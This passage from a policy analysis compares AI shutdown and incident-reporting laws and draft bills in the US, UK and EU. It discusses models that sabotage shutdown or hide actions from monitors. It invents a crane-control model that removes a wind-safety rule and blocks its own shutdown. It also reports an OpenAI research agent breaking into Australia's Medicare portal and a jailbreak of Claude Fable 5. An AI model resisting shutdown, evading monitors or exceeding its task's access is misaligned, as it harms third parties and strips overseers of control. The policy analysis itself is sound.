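3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
4. shut the model down.

The third ability applies when the company or the Secretary has identified a risk of a serious incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the company's terms of service. It is the most useful of the four for a selective correction, because a company could, for example, stop requests that look like attempts to write malware without cutting off other users. But the list does not include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

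These milder measures appear in the draft under the heading "Consideration". When writing the rule, the Secretary "shall consider" a capability based on a graduated framework. The draft's examples are:

- limiting the model's speed, its users' access or its supply of computing power;
- disabling or restricting a capability;
- suspending the model or shutting it down;
- transferring operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

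The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary could comply with the statute by considering the whole framework and then requiring only the four basic abilities.

Many descriptions of the bill miss this distinction. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the act would "authorize and establish" a graduated response framework, but the draft only authorises one. Nairametrics also presents the framework as part of the bill's proposals. Tom's Hardware lists throttling among the abilities that developers must maintain, as does Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill's title probably contributed to the confusion, since the main section names the graduated framework beside the shutdown standard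 as if they had equal force.

The difference matters because developers have the most reason to leave the optional measures unprepared. Any company that hosts its own model can turn it off, if only by cutting power to the machines, but building a tested fallback takes money and planning. In June, Claude Fable 5 apparently went offline for everyone because Anthropic lacked a selective tool, and a better shutdown switch would not have helped.

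The draft also sets no performance standard for the four abilities. SB 1047 would have required a prompt shutdown, but the draft contains no time limit, reliability target or duty to test the switch. Unless the Secretary's rule set a limit, a company that needed three days to find all copies of its model could still claim the ability to shut it down. The draft also doesn't require a switch that the model cannot interfere with, although it treats interference by a model as a serious incident.

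A related provision excuses small violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This is sensible for a form filed late, but a shutdown switch that fails in an emergency could also count as a technical defect, and the company might avoid a violation by repairing it within those 30 days.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. The binding capability rule is due 90 days after enactment, but CISA has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Developers could therefore face a legal duty for three months before the government explains what a good shutdown looks like. The Secretary must reissue the rule every year, so the second version could include the standards. The Secretary could also give companies extra time to comply with the first version, since the draft sets no compliance deadline. Still, reversing the two dates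 would make more sense. Alternatively, the first rule could cover only basic shutdown and leave graduated measures until the standards exist.

### Reports, orders and appeals

The rule would also require a company to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
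- a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- people lose control of a model, which the draft defines as the model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires a minimum amount of harm. The definition of lost control is especially broad. Its examples are serious, such as a model changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission, but the general wording could also cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. Companies might have to report many trivial events, or decide for themselves which ones Congress meant to cover.

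The Secretary may order the company to act only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it may include using any of the four abilities.

A company under an order has to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary then checks compliance, for example by inspecting the site or auditing the company, and reports the incident to Congress. Companies that violate these duties face daily fines, with a higher maximum for violations connected to an order.

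The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The draft has no rule on whether the court may suspend an order during the case. It also sets no expiry date for orders and no test for lifting one, so a company that has repaired its model would depend on the Secretary's willingness to lift the order.

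Requiring a past incident limits abuse, since an official cannot shut down a model merely because it seems dangerous. But it also rules out some of the most valuable interventions. If a developer discovered that its model gives novices working instructions for a biological weapon, the Secretary probably could not issue an order until someone had used them and enough people had died, or the model had done something else on the list. Politico's description of a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous" therefore overstates what the bill allows, as does a supporter's statement in the sponsors' announcement that the bill would let the government act on a credible risk. In the draft, credible risk appears only in the optional framework for developers.

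The rival FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would instead let the Secretary of Commerce act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not count incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Excluding it makes sense, because companies would have a reason to run fewer alarming tests if they had to report every alarming result to the government. But the exclusion could also cover tests that harm outsiders, as OpenAI's did in July. A lawyer could argue that red-teaming ends once a model escapes, because the draft defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, but the draft sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The exclusion would be safer if it ended as soon as a model under test affected systems outside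 the test.

The sponsors say their bill addresses the OpenAI incident and the June case in which the Commerce Department used an export law against Anthropic's models. The draft does not clearly cover either one. OpenAI's models acted during a test, and the sponsors say the Commerce Department was responding to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models rather than to an incident.

### An invented incident

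Suppose the act is in force in 2028 and the Secretary's rule requires only the four basic abilities. Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, spent $180 million on computing power to train a model it released in March. A port uses the model to direct its cranes. On 10 June, the model removes a rule that stops the cranes in high wind, to finish unloading a ship, and then blocks the port's attempt to switch it off. Workers cut the power by hand. One crane collapses, causing $4 million of damage but no injuries. Larkfield learns of this the same day.

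| Test in the draft | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power worth more than $100 million | $180 million | Met |
| Available to third parties | Larkfield sells access to the port and others | Met |
| $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The new model earned nothing in 2027. An older one earned $2 billion. | Met only on the wider reading |
| Outside structured testing | Ordinary commercial use | Met |
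| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | No deaths, $4 million in damage | Not met |
| Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction | The model blocked the port's attempt | Probably met |
| Loss of control | The model removed a safety restriction without permission | Met |

One kind of incident is enough, so the low damage does not matter. But if the revenue test applies to each model separately, Larkfield has no duty to report and the Secretary has no power to give an order.

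On the wider reading, Larkfield has until 25 June to report. If it uses all 15 days and the Secretary then takes three days to consult colleagues and decide, the order arrives on 28 June, 18 days after the crane fell. A proportionate order might suspend the model's use in heavy machinery without affecting other customers. Larkfield can petition until 30 June but has to obey the order in the meantime. If it petitions on the last day and hears nothing by 5 July, the petition fails. Larkfield can go to court until 27 August.

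The best correction might be to move ports back to Larkfield's older model, if that model respects the wind rule. The Secretary could arguably order this, because the draft lists four actions that an order may include but does not limit orders to them. But Larkfield might be unable to comply quickly, because no rule required it to prepare the older model as a fallback. The ports would then have to return to human schedulers, if they still employed any.

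If Larkfield had seen the same behaviour in a simulated port before release, there would have been no covered incident. The company would have owed no report under the act and could have released the model the next day.

### The bill's prospects in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before newly elected members take their seats on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

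He will be in a better position to promote it next year. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, will help lead a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no clear consensus on which proposals could become law. President Trump has also resisted measures that might hinder the industry. A kill switch requirement seems more likely to pass as part of a larger AI bill than alone, and negotiators could then change any of the wording above.

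### The UK proposal to act through data centres

In Britain, Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers". A minister could direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre", in an AI security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the powers would apply if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Ministers could therefore act earlier than the US Secretary, who has to wait for an incident.

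A power over data centres does not depend on the developer's cooperation, so it could stop an open-weight model that an unknown person was running on rented machines. No duty on the original developer could do that. The earlier version of SB 1047 had a similar advantage because it required cluster operators to have a shutdown capability.

A data centre often serves many customers, so shutting down the whole building to stop one model could also take hospital records or a bank's payments offline. A narrower direction would avoid this, but the operator may not know which customer's program is dangerous. It is also unclear whether the phrase "used or deployed by a data centre" covers customers' AI systems, since a data centre usually rents machines to companies that deploy their own.

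Under Sobel's clause, ministers would also have to make regulations before they could give directions in an emergency. For a direction to work, operators would need equipment that isolates the right machines without damaging the rest, and staff who had practised using it. The power to order a shutdown does not create either, so regulations that required the equipment and regular drills would do more to prepare a data centre than that power alone.

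The bill also uses the power capacity of a data centre's computing equipment as a threshold for whether the rules apply. An amendment from Baroness Kidron, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would extend the rules to a smaller site if the communications regulator considered that an incident there was likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. This resembles Newsom's argument that size is a poor measure of risk.

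Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated new clauses on shutdown powers on 16 June 2026. When the bill moved to the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which suggests that the Commons had not added them. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The article also reports the criticism that Britain would remain dependent on foreign technology. For example, a British minister could close a data centre in Leeds, but British customers could still reach a dangerous model running in Virginia.

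### Would a mandated switch stop a real emergency?

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion or a similar problem. He thinks officials would be more likely to misuse it or create unforeseen problems, though he accepts that the Hugging Face breach raised legitimate security concerns.

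The draft's timetable supports his point about speed. Officials may not hear of an incident until 15 days later, and they then have to consult two other parts of government, while an AI agent can copy data or attack another company in minutes. The order power is therefore close to useless in a fast emergency. It could still help when a danger lasts for weeks and the developer refuses to act, which is a real possibility if acting would lose it customers to a rival.

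His objection is less convincing against the duty to maintain a switch, because a developer that notices something wrong can use the switch immediately, without waiting for the Secretary. *Reason* concedes that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. The sponsors' strongest argument is that no current law requires developers to be able to do so. Lieu adds that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions such as making financial transactions, which leaves less time for a person to step in.

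But developers may already have these technical abilities even where no law requires them. OpenAI claims it can roll back a model worldwide, and a law that required only the four abilities might not have made its staff heed the warnings before the July breach. The law's main immediate benefit would be verification. The Secretary could subpoena documents and question staff under oath, so the public would no longer have to rely on companies' own descriptions of their switches. The law could also stop a developer from giving up control later, for example by letting partners run copies that the developer cannot reach.

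The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is useful evidence about the politics of the bill, but not about whether the shutdown capability would work. Support was also likely to be high, since few people would tell a pollster that they oppose an off switch for a dangerous machine.

Thierer's fear of misuse deserves more weight. He argues that a government switch over any communications technology is extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, and he cites the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because it would have concentrated control over speech and created a single point of failure. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower, because each order applies to one company after a defined incident. But almost any unintended goal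 could count as a loss of control, and an order could keep a popular model offline for weeks before a court ruled on it. A tighter definition and an automatic expiry date would reduce this risk without slowing the response to a real incident.

He also warns that American law does not govern Chinese systems and that regulation could put US companies at a disadvantage. The draft is not limited to American companies, but enforcing an order against a developer abroad would be difficult. As an example of the harm regulation can do, Reason cites the commercial drone industry, where years of approvals and paperwork let China move ahead. The comparison is weak because the draft does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Maintaining a basic switch would probably cost little for a company that earns $500 million a year. A full set of tested fallbacks would cost more, and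 neither Thierer nor the sponsors offer an estimate.

If the bill were rejected, the government would still have a way to shut down models. In June, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline under a law written for exports. The sponsors argue that a clear procedure is better than such improvisation, and under the bill a company would at least know how to appeal. But the draft leaves the export power in place, so officials who found the new procedure too demanding, or who wanted to act before an incident, could still use it.

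## Laws requiring response plans and incident reports

Under a plan requirement, a developer must write a procedure for handling incidents, publish it or file it with an agency, and follow it. The law lists the topics the plan must cover, and the developer decides how to address them. If the developer ignores its plan, the government can take it to court.

Legislators tend to choose this approach when regulators know less than the firms. To write a good capability requirement, officials must decide which corrections a developer needs and how quickly each should work. The engineers who run the models are best placed to answer these questions, and a plan requirement makes a company write down some of what they know. Officials can then compare companies' plans and turn the best practices into rules.

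*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, cites an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation.

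The drawback is that the company also decides how much to promise. In the earlier example, proper preparation cost $40 million a year, but a few lawyers and engineers could write a plan for a tiny fraction of that. The requirement therefore overcomes inertia only if the plan commits the company to tools it would not have built otherwise.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because this test counts all of a company's revenue, the law covers a large developer's new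 model from the day of release, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not do.

Only large developers need a plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

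Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the ten topics that a framework must address, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, decides whether to release a model and protects the model's parameters from theft. The topic most relevant to corrections is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents."

The statute does not require developers to be able to restrict a model, roll it back or shut it down. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the law firm Fisher Phillips' comparison with SB 1047, lists "No kill switch requirement" among the differences. The framework also does not have to include a fallback, a time limit or a drill. A company that promised to assemble a team of experts and inform the authorities would arguably have covered the topic.

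The duty to comply gives the framework some force, but it also rewards vague drafting. If a company writes that it will move ordinary customers to its previous model within six hours of confirming a particular danger, it is legally bound to meet that deadline. A rival that promises only "appropriate measures" can take two days without breaking the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise both companies to use the vaguer wording.

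A developer can also revise its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not prohibit a developer from dropping a promise during an emergency and explaining the change a few weeks later, although a court might not accept a change the developer made to avoid an existing duty.

The ban on misleading statements is more useful. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading claim about how it has implemented its framework, unless it makes the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that falsely says it has tested a worldwide rollback would therefore risk a penalty, though it can avoid that risk by not mentioning rollbacks.

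### What developers must report to California

Every frontier developer, large or not, has to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A smaller developer therefore has to report an incident but does not need a plan for handling one. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
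- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

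This faster duty applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. If a company discovers that its model gives novices working instructions for a biological weapon, but nobody has used them yet, none of the four definitions clearly applies. The developer then owes no report within 24 hours or 15 days. OpenAI's discovery of dangerous biology answers in its released model probably falls into this gap. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed the bill in response to opponents, limiting certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm.

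Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries, which are confidential, are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. A company's most capable model may be unreleased, so officials could learn of a danger from these summaries before customers encounter it. Because the statute requires a summary of "any assessment", how much officials learn depends on how often and how thoroughly the company assesses itself.

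A separate transparency rule could affect which correction a developer chooses. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a substantially modified version of a model, and a model retrained to remove a dangerous ability might count as substantially modified. Returning to an already documented version should not require a new report, which gives developers a small extra reason to keep earlier versions ready.

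The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first summary of incidents as due on 1 January 2027. Until California publishes it, the public will learn little about how the reporting works. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated. A low number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents happened, that few met the definition, or that developers failed to report them.

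### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The codified law, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds, its list of framework topics and its four kinds of incident. Like SB 53, it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

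New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. This could help New York challenge an evasive plan, since a promise of "appropriate measures" may describe an approach, but not in detail. The New York law is not in force, so nobody has tested this yet.

New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by investigating until it is certain.

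Reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with this office that names three contacts, and may not operate a frontier model in the state without that statement. Officials would then know whom to call in an emergency. Internal-risk summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

### The proposed federal FRONTIER Act

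Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead a group sponsoring a federal version. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced it on 23 July 2026 and that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs most from the state laws in who decides what a plan must contain. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The rules would have to address every topic the bill lists, including the response to critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary could, for example, require each framework to name the people who may withdraw a model and provide for a yearly rollback drill. Developers would then have to hold the drill, because they must comply with their frameworks.

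A company could object that the bill lets the Under Secretary regulate the document's contents but not what the company is able to do. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". Congress could settle the question by adding drills and named corrections to the list of topics. The bill does put the deadlines in a sensible order, since developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, about six months longer than the Under Secretary would have for writing the rules.

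The bill also uses different financial tests. It defines a large developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Officials would apply the test at the start of each month. A company that has already spent $1 billion and passes $50 million in revenue in March would qualify on 1 April and need a framework by the end of June, provided the law has been in force long enough. Under the state laws, it would not need a framework until it had completed a calendar year with more than $500 million in revenue. However, the federal planning duty would not apply to a research company that spends billions and sells nothing.

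The bill would require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Its definition of an incident is broader than the state laws' because it includes unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm.

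The bill does not define "loss of control", though, and disputes about such terms can last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

A developer may redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Redaction is reasonable for an emergency plan, since an attacker who knows that a filter triggers at 3% bad responses can stay at 2%. The California and New York laws require the developer to explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. The federal bill would also require the developer to send the original to the Under Secretary, so at least one official outside the company could read the full plan.

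The FRONTIER Act would replace much of the state legislation. Its sponsors intend the pre-emption clause, which limits state law, to cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois statute. If the federal minimum requirements proved weak, states could not add stronger ones of the same kind. The bill also provides for yearly audits and emergency orders against dangerous models.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

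The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it from theft and attack. The provider must also report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

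The article does not explain how to do any of this, but the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Commission published the code, which is voluntary, in July 2025. Signatories give the AI Office a written framework, which must state in advance how the company will judge whether a model's risk is acceptable.

The Code goes further than the American laws. Signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risk is unacceptable or they can foresee that it soon will be. They also promise to add safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding. This commits them to making a correction, whereas SB 53 requires companies only to describe how they respond to incidents. But signatories judge for themselves what risk is acceptable and what action is necessary, and the Code sets no time limit for withdrawing a model.

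The deadline for a signatory's first report of a serious incident is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories' reports include what they have done or intend to do in response.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still binds companies that do not sign, but they must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. A non-signatory could use a different procedure for withdrawing a model, but would have to persuade officials that it works equally well. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, whether or not the provider signed.

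| Law | Who needs a plan | What the plan says about incidents | Must a correction be technically possible? | Deadline for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | How the developer approaches identifying and responding to them | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | How the developer handles them, in detail | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
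| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | How the developer responds, subject to federal minimum requirements | Not in the bill, though the minimum requirements might lead to it | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Signatories restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risk is unacceptable | No separate duty, but the promise depends on it | Two to 15 days for signatories, "without undue delay" for others |

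### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. The dates below are Australian.

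| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of past agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
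| 14 September | They begin checking whether the vulnerability is real. |
| 15 September | The agency reports the incident to Australia's cybersecurity centre. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's public account of the breach appears in the press. |

The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage.

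A duty to report within 15 days of discovery would have shortened the delay, but not by much. Taking 12 August as the day of discovery, the two American deadlines give these results:

| | Latest date for notice | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 September | 83 |
| 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 69 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 57 |

The longer deadline would have saved at least 14 days and the shorter one at least 26. Both would have saved more if OpenAI found the incident somewhat before 12 August, which it may have. An earlier warning would have let Services Australia start its repairs sooner, which matters because another attacker could have found the same weakness.

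But 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents, and could discourage it from looking. Better monitoring would have helped more. If OpenAI had caught the break-in on the day it happened, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 July, a week before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A report would not have stopped that attack by itself, but someone outside the company would have known by then that OpenAI's agents were breaking into other people's systems.

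SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, no model parameters were stolen and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The agent got around a government website's defences, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not have mattered. The FRONTIER Act might have applied, if an agent breaking into a website while researching public spending counts as a loss of control.

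Even a report to California might not have reached Australia. The statute lets the state pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies or to the US federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. To protect the victims of AI agents, a law would have to require the developer to notify them as well as its own regulator.

The notice also has to reach the right people. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and senior cybersecurity officials learned of the incident. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, told Australia's ABC that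 OpenAI's report did not meet the government's expectation of timely, complete notice to the right recipient. The government itself caused part of the nine-day delay, and a law naming one staffed office to receive such reports might have prevented that part.

Australian officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken any existing law. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If the government copied the American definitions of an incident, another break-in of this kind could also go unreported.

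### What published plans say about corrections

Critics argue that a company can satisfy a plan requirement with vague promises that it has never rehearsed. Published safety frameworks partly support this criticism.

Magic's policy, discussed earlier, left the full set of measures for later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific before its rewrite in February 2026. It committed the company to replacing a deployed model with a less capable one if Anthropic could not otherwise make the model safe enough. Anthropic also promised to run emergency exercises, including ones in which it would have to restrict access to a model. But the policy set no time limit for the replacement, and outsiders could not tell from it whether the exercises had gone well.

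xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 mentions a full shutdown. If keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, xAI might shut it down temporarily while it worked out a more targeted response. This plan is clear about the most drastic correction, but it leaves the milder ones until after the emergency has begun.

These frameworks therefore name real corrections, which is better than the critics' worst case. They are much weaker on how long a correction would take and whether anyone has practised it. Anthropic and xAI wrote theirs before SB 53 took effect, so those two show what companies promise voluntarily. Because a broken promise now carries a fine, a binding framework could be more careful or vaguer.

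The 30-minute rule that OpenAI introduced for its most severe alerts after the July incident is more precise. An official could use the company's logs to check whether it followed such a rule, but could hardly check a promise to respond appropriately.

Legislators could ask for this kind of precision without choosing the corrections themselves. They could require a developer to state, for each correction in its plan, what would trigger it, who can order it, how long it should take, which fallback customers would get and when staff last practised it. The company would supply the answers, so regulators would not need to know more than they do now. Regulators would also learn more from a missing practice date than from general statements about the company's commitment to safety.

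The law would need to set a minimum standard for at least some of the answers so that companies can't set themselves easy targets. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could serve as that standard. California would probably have to amend SB 53 to add one, because the legislature removed even the attorney general's proposed power to adjust which developers the law covers.

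## Government orders to restrict or withdraw a model

A company can satisfy a plan requirement with a document, but it has to carry out a correction order with whatever tools it has when the order arrives. Unless it can cut off only the customers the order covers, it has to cut off everyone or break the law.

This gives developers a financial reason to prepare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model earns $20m a day and an order bars customers who bring in 30% of that revenue for 18 days. A developer that can block only those customers loses $108m, while one that has to shut the model down for everyone loses $360m, or $252m more. If a developer expects such an order once in 20 years, being able to block only some customers is worth $12.6m a year to it. The developer bears this whole loss, so it has this incentive even if nearly all the harm from an incident would fall on other people.

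A company will prepare only for orders it can foresee, and a tool that suits one order may be useless for the next. The company might even prefer to stay unprepared. Officials will hesitate to order a restriction that would disconnect hospitals and banks, so a developer that cannot restrict its model more narrowly may receive fewer orders.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave a small group of partners access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work.

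On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National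 Cyber Director Sean Cairncross urged a voluntary withdrawal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, later said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides could be describing the same conversation, since a request for more time would have sounded like a refusal to officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon.

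The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable.

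Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A company can estimate a user's location from the internet connection, but blocking foreign connections would not have been enough. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Seattle, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### The reasons given and the dispute over them

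Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). In public, officials mostly talked about the jailbreak. The two concerns are compatible, since a foreign spy agency could use a jailbreak, but they call for different corrections. The developer should check its users to address the first, and fix the safeguards for everybody, including Americans, to address the second.

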